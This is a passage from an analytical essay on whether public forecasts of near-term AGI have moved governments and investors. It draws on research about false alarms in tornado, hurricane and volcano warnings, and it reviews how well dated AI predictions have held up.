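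An intelligence explosion is the runaway feedback loop that Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about, so this was a significant departure from comparing AI to electricity. The essay did not set policy, and a government that accepts the danger may still race if it expects its rival to. But the warning stressed a danger to both countries. If Chinese leaders share that view, they have more reason to seek an agreement than if they believed only that AGI was near.

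### Did forecasts or capabilities move governments?

Demonstrations of what AI can do explain several of these decisions better than forecasts do. China published its 2017 plan two months after Google's program AlphaGo beat the country's top player at the board game Go, a defeat that Chinese commentators called a "Sputnik moment". Officials had probably begun writing the plan before the match, given how little time two months is for a national strategy, but the match helped them win attention and money for it. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day that Trump cancelled Biden's AI order, and Sacks cited the model as proof that Trump had been right.

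The June 2026 order is the clearest case. Forecasts of AGI within a few years had been circulating in Washington since at least 2024, and the administration had resisted almost any rule that might slow AI companies. It changed course within two months of the Mythos announcement, and the tests it introduced were for hacking, the ability that had caused alarm. Officials would have had reason to test for hacking even if they thought AGI was fifty years away. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) connected the order with growing attention to what advanced models could do in cyberattacks. Another legal commentary, on Mondaq, called the emergence of such models the catalyst. These lawyers were judging from outside, but the timing and content of the order support their view.

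Aschenbrenner therefore seems to have been more accurate about what would prompt Washington to act than about how it would act. He had named autonomous hacking as a possible trigger and expected the mood to change in 2026 or 2027. He also predicted a government project by 2027 or 2028. The demonstration led to a testing scheme instead, though his deadline for the project has not yet passed. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, an earlier draft of the scheme was not adopted because of worries about competitiveness.

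Capabilities and announcements are not completely separate causes. Most officials never used Mythos, and learned about it from a company that said it was too dangerous to release. This was also a warning, but about an existing model that the government could test. An official who had spent two years hearing forecasts that AI would soon become a decisive weapon might also have taken a warning about a hacking model more seriously.

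The Super Intelligence Force is harder to explain. In the weeks before Trump announced it, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Huang and Brockman said that AGI had arrived or nearly had. Because the model and the claims came at about the same time, timing can't show which influenced him. Records of what his advisers told him might settle the question, but so far the public has only his posts and remarks.

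## Whether talk of near AGI has drawn investment

Announcements that AGI is near could speed up an AI race by influencing investors as well as governments. Investors have put enormous sums into AI, but they have also seen the products improve and customers pay for them, so it is hard to tell how much of the investment came from talk of AGI. The clearest evidence that such talk drew investment comes from the years before AI companies had much to sell.

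### Why investors pay more for a nearer payoff

Suppose an investor expects AGI to bring a payoff of $100 billion and could earn 10% a year on other investments. A payoff n years away is worth today $100 billion divided by 1.1ⁿ, which is about $24 billion if AGI is fifteen years away and $62 billion if it is five years away. Moving the date ten years closer multiplies the present value by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. For an investor who demands 20% a year, as many backers of risky startups do, the factor is about 6.2.

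The investor must also expect to collect the payoff. A rival could take the market, a government could take over the company, or a catastrophe could leave nobody alive to collect. OpenAI has warned investors that it is hard to know what role money will play after AGI. If the news that moves AGI from fifteen years away to five also cuts the investor's chance of collecting from 80% to 31%, the investment is worth no more than before, because the lower chance offsets the benefit of an earlier payoff.

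### How safety writing helped start AI companies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, at first wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence and later became one of the best-known writers on its dangers. According to *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025), Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders, influenced Thiel's early investments in AI and helped connect Thiel with DeepMind. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also says he helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder.

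Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In 2015 Altman, who had publicly called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's survival, wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly build it anyway, so someone other than Google should do it first. They helped found OpenAI that December. In February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", as quoted by Smoking Robot (2023). Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The tweet was partly a retort, because Yudkowsky had been accusing companies like Altman's of endangering everyone. But Altman knew why he had started OpenAI, and Hagey's account of DeepMind supports his other claims.

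People worried about AI also provided much of Anthropic's early money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who became concerned about AI after reading Yudkowsky, led its first funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and major donor to work on AI risk who was later convicted of fraud, led the next round, of $580 million.

These investors and founders believed the warnings about AGI. They wanted careful people to build it before careless ones did, so the warnings gave them a reason to fund development. But they were persuaded mainly by the claim that superintelligence was possible and would matter more than anything else. A near date was much less important to the argument, and Yudkowsky's influence would probably have been similar if everyone had expected AGI in 2050.

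It is also hard to say how much later AI would have developed without these companies. In 2012 a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and Google soon bought its creators' startup. Large technology companies were therefore going to spend heavily on AI anyway. They might have spent less on general systems, since few of their researchers then described AGI as a goal.

### What Anthropic told investors in 2023

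In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on documents Anthropic had prepared for investors. The company hoped to raise up to $5 billion over two years and planned a model ten times as capable as the best then available. It predicted that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that whoever trained the best ones in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

The pitch gave no date for AGI, but it used both parts of the present-value argument, that the payoff was close and that the winner would keep it. The company, founded by people worried about AI, told investors that they had about three years to back the winner. Its argument also resembled the case for a national race, with companies in place of countries.

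That autumn, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google up to $2 billion. Both companies sell cloud computing and gained Anthropic as a large customer. Amazon also needed a way to compete with Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. The pitch shows what Anthropic thought would persuade investors, but Amazon and Google had good reasons to invest even if they ignored the pitch's prediction.

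### Aschenbrenner's fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund is the clearest case of a forecast attracting money. He launched it in June 2024 alongside the essays in which he called AGI by 2027 plausible, and named both Situational Awareness. He told Dwarkesh Patel, "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x." According to Fortune (2025), his first backers included the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, and Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. His director of research was Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*.

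Aschenbrenner was in his early twenties and had never managed a fund, so investors had little to judge him on except his ideas and his contacts. Graham Duncan, an experienced investor who put in his own money, told Fortune that he had found the essays provocative. Aschenbrenner's opinion also influenced people outside the fund. When DeepSeek's R1 model caused AI shares to fall in January 2025, a major technology fund reportedly kept its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine."

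By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. At its peak in 2026 it had $45 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Its profits explain only part of this growth. *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI* (Lutz, 2026) gives a total return of more than 1,000% from late 2024 to mid-2026. The fund had already made 47% in the first half of 2025, so its returns after that would have turned $1.5 billion into roughly $11 billion. New investors must have added billions more, but by then they could see the fund's very large profits and didn't have to rely on an essay.

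The fund had also borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. In July 2026 traders began to doubt that spending on AI infrastructure would pay off, and some memory-chip shares fell by 30%. The fund sold most of its listed shares to the investment firm Citadel at a 10% discount and lost about $30 billion that month. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* (Beren, 2026) compared the fund's filings for the end of June and the end of September. But those filings leave out private stakes, and Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reported that the fund was buying AI shares and options again.

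The latest figures come from a letter to investors dated 24 November, which Dina (2026) described in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September. It has stopped borrowing and is closed to new money for now. According to Lutz, it still manages more than $10 billion. It has kept an early stake in Anthropic, which went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

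It is less clear how much this sped up AI. When a fund buys listed shares, the money goes to whoever sold them, and the company benefits only indirectly, because a higher share price makes it cheaper to raise capital. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement, which funds much work on AI risk, told Fortune that a fund of this size was "meaningfully providing capital". That is most plausible for the Anthropic stake, provided the fund bought new shares rather than existing ones. Some of Aschenbrenner's former colleagues agreed with his forecasts but objected that he had turned safety researchers' warnings into a sales pitch.

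### What bond and share prices can show

Economists have looked for signs that investors in general expect AI to transform the economy, usually starting with the interest rate on long-term government bonds. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, explains why this rate should rise if people expect either enormous wealth or extinction. In both cases they have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher interest.

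Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found the opposite. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Around these dates, yields on long-term US government bonds fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

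They then divided the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The median forecast date for a demanding form of general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of the other 13. The fall in yields was statistically significant only for the 17 releases where the date moved closer. Over the 15 trading days either side of a release, the change in the forecast date had a correlation of 0.59 with the change in the 20-year yield, so yields tended to fall more when the date moved closer by a larger amount. Over 30 days either side, the correlation was only 0.17, which could easily be chance.

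Yields may have fallen for several reasons. In the simplest economic model, the fall means that investors became more pessimistic about growth, or thought either extinction or limitless abundance less likely. But AI profits may go mostly to rich people, who save more of their income and so bid up bond prices. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi doubt this, because the cost of insuring against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases.

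This evidence can't separate the effect of AGI forecasts from that of product news. Every date in the study is that of a product release, and the people forecasting on Metaculus had seen the same new model as the bond traders. If a forecast and a yield move together, both may be responding to the model. Company heads also tend to talk about AGI when they release a model. A lower bond yield doesn't mean money has gone into AI. Nvidia's share price and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, mostly moved no more than usual around the releases, perhaps because investors had expected them.

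A better test would use dates when someone published an influential forecast without releasing a product. There are few such dates, and other news can easily hide a forecast's effect on share prices. *AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025, when Nvidia's shares fell by almost 8% because President Trump had announced sweeping tariffs the day before.

### Investors who believe the date but not the danger

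In the debate over Holly Elmore's objections to timeline talk, one reader asked why safety advocates try to persuade the public that AGI is near. The reader argued that investors who believe this but do not care about the danger will rush to fund the race and bring AGI closer.

One researcher who published a paper on AGI timelines said they had worried beforehand that it would attract investment, but did not think it had. In the researcher's experience, hardly anyone sincerely believes that AGI is near without being frightened by it. When investors who are not frightened say AGI is near, they usually mean that AI companies' revenue will grow a hundredfold in five years, not that those companies could soon impose a global dictatorship. Venture capitalists who believe the milder version mostly want to back startups that build products on existing models, because few have enough money to invest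 in the leading developers. Those who do, such as Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, probably think they have better information than any published paper.

The author admitted that the people who got in touch might not be typical. Readers could also have bought shares in listed companies without contacting the author, who had noticed no jump in Nvidia's price after publication. The absence of a jump is weak evidence, because Nvidia's shares often moved by 3% in a day and nobody could have picked out the effect of one paper. Even a 1% rise would have added $30 billion to the company's value, which was about $3 trillion in early 2025.

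The argument about large investors is stronger. SoftBank can ask OpenAI for its accounts and see its unreleased models, so it has little need for a public forecast. Many readers who accept short timelines probably do come to fear AI, as claimed, but Altman, Tallinn and Aschenbrenner all took the danger seriously and still put money or effort into building AI or profiting from it. To discourage investment, a warning has to persuade people that funding even a careful developer will make things worse.

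### How much products and revenue explain

Since late 2022, investors have had plenty of reasons to fund AI that don't depend on predictions of AGI. ChatGPT reached about 100 million users within two months of its launch, and Microsoft invested a reported $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023. That May, Nvidia forecast quarterly sales of $11 billion, when analysts had expected about $7 billion, and its shares rose 24% in a day. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion that August. An investor who expected only a few more years of such growth would have wanted to invest.

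Competition explains some of the earlier investment too. Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and both companies described the aim as building AGI. But in an email that year, later released in an antitrust case against Google, Microsoft's technology chief said he was very worried about Google's lead in AI. He was reacting to what Google's systems could already do.

*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, an essay from late 2025, blames optimism about AI's abilities for fuelling investment. But in the discussion below it, its author said they had read every analyst's report they could find and hadn't seen AGI treated as a serious consideration. The analysts expected AI to help with office work, online shopping and customer service. Goldman (2025), by contrast, described Silicon Valley investors as betting that AGI was "right around the corner". Both accounts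 could be right, since a few investors with strong beliefs can fund a startup, while spending on data centres depends on the much larger group that owns shares in big technology companies.

Talk of AGI therefore probably had its largest effect before 2022, when founders could start a company with a few million dollars and a persuasive idea. Revenue and visible progress are enough to explain most of the investment since then, and another forecast from a safety advocate is unlikely to add much. Forecasts from company heads may matter more, because they reach investors who are deciding how many years of future growth to pay for. When those investors began to doubt the returns in July 2026, AI shares fell sharply, even though Aschenbrenner and others still expected superintelligence within a few years.

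## What research on tornado, hurricane and other disaster warnings shows about false alarms

The other main worry about announcing that AGI is near is that people will stop listening if the predicted year passes without it. Weather forecasters have a similar problem. In the five years to early 2014, 74% of American tornado warnings were false alarms, according to Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*. Field studies disagree about whether people who live with so many false alarms become less likely to take shelter, while controlled experiments have found a cry-wolf effect that is usually modest.

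### When a warning is worth acting on

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L. If the danger has probability p, going without the precaution means an average loss of pL, so under the cost-loss rule the precaution is worthwhile when p is greater than C/L.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run to help, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, the cost of responding (C) is $60 and the loss it would prevent (L) is $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, though up to 90% of his warnings might be false alarms. But the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

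Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, similarly argues that if losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as a wasted trip up the hill, it is worth putting up with as many as 99 false alarms to stop one attack. Grace points out that Aesop's boy was lying, whereas people now talk of "crying wolf" when an honest warning comes to nothing. People who see real risks from AI may then keep quiet because they think they will get only one chance to raise the alarm. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* applies the same reasoning to nuclear war and AI. A danger with a 5% chance usually doesn't happen, but that doesn't make the warning wrong.

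One reader replied to Grace that a shepherd and the neighbours may have different amounts at stake. If a wolf attack would be 100 times as bad for the shepherd as raising an alarm, the shepherd should warn when the chance of a wolf reaches 1%. If an attack would be only 10 times as bad for the neighbours as answering the alarm, they should respond only when the chance is above 10%. After enough false alarms, the neighbours would stop coming even when there was a wolf.

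The neighbours have this problem because every shout sounds the same. Suppose the shepherd shouts 100 times: 90 times when the chance of a wolf is 2%, and ten times when it is 40%. On average, 5.8 of the shouts will be followed by a wolf, so neighbours who respond only when the chance is at least 10% should ignore them all. If the shepherd called out the probability each time, they could ignore the 90 and come for the ten, when they would meet an average of four of the 5.8 wolves. People who stop responding after many false alarms may therefore be acting rationally, because they have learned that the average warning isn't worth responding to.

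### Allowing for people who ignore warnings

Roulston and Smith also asked when a forecaster should warn if false alarms make people less likely to comply. If a share q of people act on a warning, its expected cost is qC + (1 − q)pL, because those who ignore it still face the full risk. In the simplest version of their model, every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common, and q equals the threshold for warning. For example, 60% of people act on a warning if the forecaster warns only at 60% or above, but only 1% do if the threshold is 1%.

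Suppose protection costs 1% of the loss. By their formula, warning whenever the probability of the event reaches 1% would cut the total expected cost by 98% if everyone obeyed, but by only 1% if compliance depends on the threshold. In the second case, the best threshold is about 58%, which cuts the cost by 38%. The UK's Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather.

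A high threshold helps much less if forecasters are rarely that confident. If people also respond only to near-certain forecasts, choosing the best threshold saves less than 5%, because the forecaster hardly ever has a warning that people would heed. Someone worried about AGI may be in this position, since the evidence might not become overwhelming until it is too late to prepare. But Roulston and Smith had to assume how compliance falls as false alarms increase, and admitted that researchers understood this poorly.

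Volcano forecasts show that many false alarms can be worthwhile when people do comply. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) used past seismic records to work out how much a forecasting model would have saved at several volcanoes. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, acting on the model's alerts would have cut losses by about 90%, with 40 false alarms. Closing the hiking trails 40 times would have done little harm compared with the deaths. At Whakaari in New Zealand, the researchers assumed that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five causes a loss of $20 million. A missed eruption therefore costs $4 million on average, so under the cost-loss rule a precaution is worthwhile if the chance of an eruption is above 12.5%.

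Ardid and colleagues tested the model on only one eruption at Ontake, and they assumed that people would keep obeying the alerts. Compliance is easier to get when officials can close a trail than when each family decides for itself. The benefits may also take a long time to appear. Late in the record for Ruapehu, another New Zealand volcano, the cumulative cost of precautions overtook the cost of doing nothing, after a long period without a harmful eruption. The precautions would have looked like a waste at that point, although the risk had not gone away.

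### What people did after tornado and hurricane warnings

The evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths comes mainly from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009). Simmons and Sutter compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios, using a regression to allow for other differences. When the local ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher. The results were similar when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods.

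These are large effects, but Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and didn't observe whether people took shelter. Areas where tornadoes are hard to forecast may also be more dangerous in ways the regression didn't control for. In the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, James Spann, a weather forecaster in Birmingham, Alabama, said he had "no doubt" that false alarms killed people in 2011. Almost 80% of warnings in Birmingham were false, but one deadly season can't show how many people would have sheltered with fewer false alarms.

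Forecasters who wait for better evidence issue fewer false alarms, but they also miss more tornadoes and give shorter notice. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and warning times had about equally large effects on casualties. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer to reduce false alarms.

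Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned households after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings, usually within a month, and asked what people had done in response. They completed 804 interviews and compared the answers with each county's actual false alarm ratio over three years. In their model, a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with 18% lower odds of taking any action in response to the latest event, and 39% lower odds of taking shelter instead of doing nothing.

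People's impressions of false alarms didn't predict what they did. When asked to rate how frequent false alarms were in their area from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although the true ratio in most of the areas was above 50%. People may respond to experience without being able to describe it. But the study covered only 17 events, so the false alarm ratio could take at most 17 values however many people the researchers interviewed. The results would be similar if storms looked more frightening in the counties with low ratios. Only 11% of the sampled households took part, and 31% of respondents were over 65, compared with 13% of the counties' residents. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about their result.

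Having a family emergency plan mattered at least as much as the false alarm record. In the study's model, households without a plan had about 54% lower odds of taking action, the same difference as for a false alarm ratio 38 points higher. Preparing people before a warning may therefore help as much as making warnings more accurate.

In a large regional survey, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (*False Alarms and Missed Events*, 2015) found that people who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves in an imagined tornado warning. People's impressions of accuracy partly reflected the actual record of warnings and tornadoes where they lived. This supports the usual explanation of the cry-wolf effect, in which errors reduce trust and lower trust reduces action. But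 people may act differently in a real storm than they say they would.

The largest of these studies had contrary results. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States in four surveys and compared their answers with county records. Neither the actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to protect themselves. Perhaps people who pay close attention to warnings notice more false alarms and also respond to more warnings. Lim and colleagues concluded that worries about a complacent public might be exaggerated.

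The evidence for a cry-wolf effect is even weaker for hurricanes. In 1996, hurricanes Bertha and Fran both prompted evacuations of the South Carolina coast but came ashore in North Carolina (Dow, 1998). Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied how residents responded to the two evacuation orders and found no clear evidence that the first false alarm had made people less willing to leave the second time. Evacuating is a much greater burden than going down to a cellar, so one might have expected people to resent these false alarms more.

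The field evidence is therefore mixed, although guidance sometimes presents it as settled. For example, the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) states without qualification that people gradually become less likely to act early when many warnings about a hazard prove false.

### What experiments found

In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign people to get more or fewer false alarms, so differences between places can't explain the result. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had 354 psychology students play the role of a company deciding each night whether to treat a town's roads against ice. Treatment cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty. By the cost-loss rule, the students should have treated the roads whenever the chance of freezing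 was above 20%.

In an experiment described in PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), students got a computer's advice on whether to treat roads for ice. For one group, 29 of the 45 recommendations to treat the roads were false alarms (64%). A second group got more cautious advice, and 38 of its 56 recommendations to treat were false alarms (68%). The second group trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less often and earned less. The effect was moderate, and making the advice slightly less cautious than normal didn't significantly improve compliance. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast helped more than reducing false alarms did.

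Only two of the cautious computer's 11 extra recommendations were for nights that froze. Following all 11 would have cost $11,000 and saved $10,000, so the students lost little by ignoring them. But the students couldn't tell which recommendations were the extra ones, and some ignored good advice as well.

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) studied how the form of a warning changes this effect. In each of 100 rounds of a game, students chose whether to pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. Some saw the exact probability of a loss in each round, some saw only advice on what to do, some saw both, and the rest knew only that the risk averaged 50%. The table shows the results when protection cost 75 tokens, which made it worth buying only if the probability of a loss was above 75%.

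| What the students saw | Took the risk when that was best | Paid for protection when that was best |
|---|---|---|
| Only the average risk | 77% | 22% |
| Probability | 81% | 88% |
| Advice | 86% | 62% |
| Probability and advice | 83% | 82% |

Advice worked well when it told students to do what they would have done anyway, but much less well when it told them to pay for protection they would otherwise have skipped. When protection was cheap, students usually chose it, and advice worked less well when it told them to take the risk.

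False alarms explain part of the gap. Bolton and Katok found that the more wrong forecasts a student had already seen, the less likely the student was to follow a forecast that called for the unusual choice. By their estimates, ten more wrong forecasts cut the odds of following it by about 40% for students who saw probabilities and about 60% for students who saw only advice. Wrong forecasts didn't make students less likely to follow advice that agreed with their usual choice. People who lose faith in a forecast seem to go back to what they would have done without it, which for most people who hear about AGI means doing nothing.

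Both experiments used students, but Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, recruited members of the British public for an online game about extreme seasons. In each of ten seasons, players saw a forecast and said how many of their 500 points they would give up for full protection. During the first nine seasons, one group got accurate probabilities and had false alarms about 13% of the time. Another group got forecasts that exaggerated the danger and had false alarms about 48% of the time.

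Players who got more false alarms offered less for protection after a warning, but the effect was small compared with that of the forecast probability. Even after many false alarms, they offered more when the forecast probability was higher. A third group, whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons, offered more for protection whether or not they got a warning, which suggests that an unexpected disaster makes people more careful in general.

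People can also lose trust in a forecaster who misses a disaster. According to Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, the survey by Ripberger and colleagues linked the belief that forecasters had missed tornadoes to lower trust in warnings and less willingness to comply with them. Someone who stays silent about a danger in order to protect their credibility may therefore lose it anyway if the danger turns out to be real.

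### Why field and laboratory results differ

Field researchers can't choose who hears false alarms. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues point out that forecast accuracy varies from place to place, and so do people's incomes, their attitudes to risk and the dangers they face. Any of these other differences could hide a cry-wolf effect or create the appearance of one. Researchers also measure different things. Some count deaths, some ask people to recall what they did recently, and others ask what people would do in a hypothetical storm. False alarms might affect one of these measures without affecting the others.

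Experiments avoid these problems but make false alarms unusually easy to notice. Bolton and Katok's students learned within seconds whether each forecast had been right, and played all 100 rounds in about 45 minutes. The National Weather Service, by contrast, doesn't tell the public when a tornado warning was false. Most people in the survey by Trainor and colleagues thought false alarms were rare, and people can't hold errors against a forecaster if they haven't noticed them. So the experiments probably show how people respond when they keep track of false alarms, which most people in the field studies probably didn't do.

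The stakes also differ, since a student who ignores good advice loses a few cents, while someone who ignores a tornado warning may lose a child. Fear may make people tolerate more false alarms. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, found some tolerance even in a laboratory. They asked people how much they would pay for warning signals of different quality. When the bad event was unlikely, people lowered their offers by less than the extra false alarms would cost them. So people may accept a high false alarm ratio when they choose a warning system, then become annoyed when the false alarms happen.

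Laboratory studies may be the better guide to AGI predictions in one respect. Journalists, rival forecasters and opponents of regulation have good reasons to track these predictions and will remind the public when a famous one fails, while few people do this for tornado warnings.

### Near misses and explanations

The National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. The public doesn't always use that definition. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen as predicted, such as a funnel cloud that never reached the ground. Another 35% described a warning given without good cause, and some of them thought forecasters had lied. About 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes.

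A warning is more likely to seem reasonable when the disaster narrowly misses. South Carolinians who evacuated in 1996 could see on television what the hurricanes had done to North Carolina, which may help explain why Dow and Cutter found so little loss of trust. But someone who ignores an evacuation order and comes through a near miss unharmed may decide that staying at home is safe.

Explaining how forecasters reach their advice seems to help less than showing the probability. In a second experiment, with 118 students, Bolton and Katok told some of them exactly how the game calculated its advice from the cost, the loss and the probability. This made little difference, whereas showing students the probability made them much more likely to pay for protection when they should. Bolton and Katok didn't test an explanation given after a failed forecast, which is what an AGI forecaster would need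 if a predicted year passed without AGI.

### How far the findings apply to AGI

A person in a tornado-prone county may hear dozens of warnings, but few people will hear the same forecaster name dozens of dates for AGI. If Bolton and Katok's estimates applied to AGI forecasts, one wrong forecast would cut the odds that someone followed the next one by only about 5%, or 9% if the forecaster gave advice without a probability. A single miss could matter much more with AGI, because listeners have little else to judge the forecaster on. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who saw large errors early on still trusted the forecasts less after the forecasts had improved. Listeners may also treat everyone who warns about AI as one source, so that a forecaster who never named a year loses trust when someone else's date passes without AGI. The tornado studies can't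 be used to test this, because nearly all American tornado warnings come from one agency.

A tornado warning is usually over within an hour, whereas a forecast of AGI may take years to prove wrong. Many listeners will have forgotten it by then, which protects the forecaster, and a careful forecaster can revise the date as evidence comes in. But people may also decide that a warning was false before its time is up. Earlier research by Simmons and Sutter found that more notice of a tornado reduced casualties only up to about 15 minutes. With longer notice, there were more deaths than with no warning, possibly because people who waited and saw nothing concluded that it was a false alarm. The comparison with AGI is loose, because people waiting for AGI won't be taking shelter and can carry on with ordinary work. But it suggests that an early warning needs to give people something useful to do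 while they wait.

Observers can usually establish whether a tornado touched down, but people may not agree on whether an AGI forecast has failed, as the dispute over GPT-6 Astra showed. Even if AGI arrives when forecast, many people will call the warning a false alarm if the technology causes no disaster in its first few years.

A warning about AGI can also change whether or when AGI arrives. If governments slow AI development after a warning and AGI then fails to arrive by the predicted year, the warning will look wrong even though it may have worked. Readers of Grace's essay raised this problem for dangers in general. The disaster-warning studies offer little help with it, because a warning doesn't change whether a tornado or hurricane happens.

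Weather forecasters also have less to gain from alarming people than most people who announce that AGI is near. Company heads are raising money and safety advocates want new laws, so listeners have more reason to suspect their motives when a prediction fails. Some people in the survey by Trainor and colleagues suspected even tornado forecasters, who have no product to sell, of lying. If false alarms lead to inaction by reducing trust, as Ripberger and colleagues found, a missed date should do more damage to a speaker whom people already distrust. Advocates can still make recommendations, since advice together with a probability worked nearly as well in Bolton and Katok's experiment as the better of the two alone.

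The largest difference between tornado warnings and AGI warnings is in the precautions people would take. Sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes, so even a small chance of being hit justifies it. A long pause in AI development could greatly reduce incomes and delay medicines, and officials can't be sure it would work. If a precaution removes only a fraction r of the danger, it is worthwhile only when p is greater than C/(rL), where p is the probability of the disaster, C is the loss from taking the precaution and L is the loss from the disaster. Suppose the loss from a pause would be 1% of the loss from the disaster. The pause is worthwhile above a 1% risk if it would certainly prevent the disaster, but only above 10% if it would remove a tenth of the risk.

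People who agree on the probability, like the shepherd and the neighbours, can therefore disagree about the response. An official who puts the chance of disaster at 5% might reasonably reject that pause but still pay for outside testing of new models, if the testing costs a thousandth as much as the disaster and removes a tenth of the risk. Testing would then be worthwhile if the chance of disaster were anywhere above 1%. Cheap measures like this also do less harm to the person who asked for them if the danger turns out to be smaller than expected, because nobody has given up much in response to the warning.

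## The record of dated AI predictions, and the case for making them

Most people who predict AGI have named a date that hasn't arrived yet, so we can't check those predictions yet. But some of them also predicted what AI would be able to do by earlier dates, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the predictions with what happened.

### What a dated prediction is good for

A claim that AI will soon change everything can't be proved wrong, because it has no date and no test. Anyone can check a prediction that the best model will score 85% on a particular benchmark by the middle of the year. If the prediction fails, the forecaster learns that some assumption was wrong, and sometimes which one. Forecasters who are repeatedly right give strangers a reason to listen to their next prediction.

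Daniel Kokotajlo built his reputation on dated predictions. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, he wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of how AI would develop. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the language models of the time could barely add single-digit numbers. Kokotajlo expected chatbots, then models that would write notes to themselves as they reasoned, then agents working in teams. He also expected that by 2023 AI companies would earn enough to recover the cost of training runs above $100 million. OpenAI hired him in 2022.

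Some of his dates were too late. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat humans at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but both happened in 2022. His larger mistakes were about society. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, found that his technical forecasts mostly held up but his political and cultural ones mostly didn't. He had expected a surge of AI propaganda, chatbots that changed people's political views, and an internet divided into separate ideological zones.

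Nardo's explanation is that a forecaster can extend a graph of computing power or benchmark scores, but has no such graph for how voters or governments will react. People who trust Kokotajlo on what AI will be able to do therefore have less reason to trust him on what the US or Chinese government will do about it. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the success of the 2021 story, because it made many separate claims, but selection may have contributed, since many people made predictions that year and readers remember the good ones.

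### What *AI 2027* predicted

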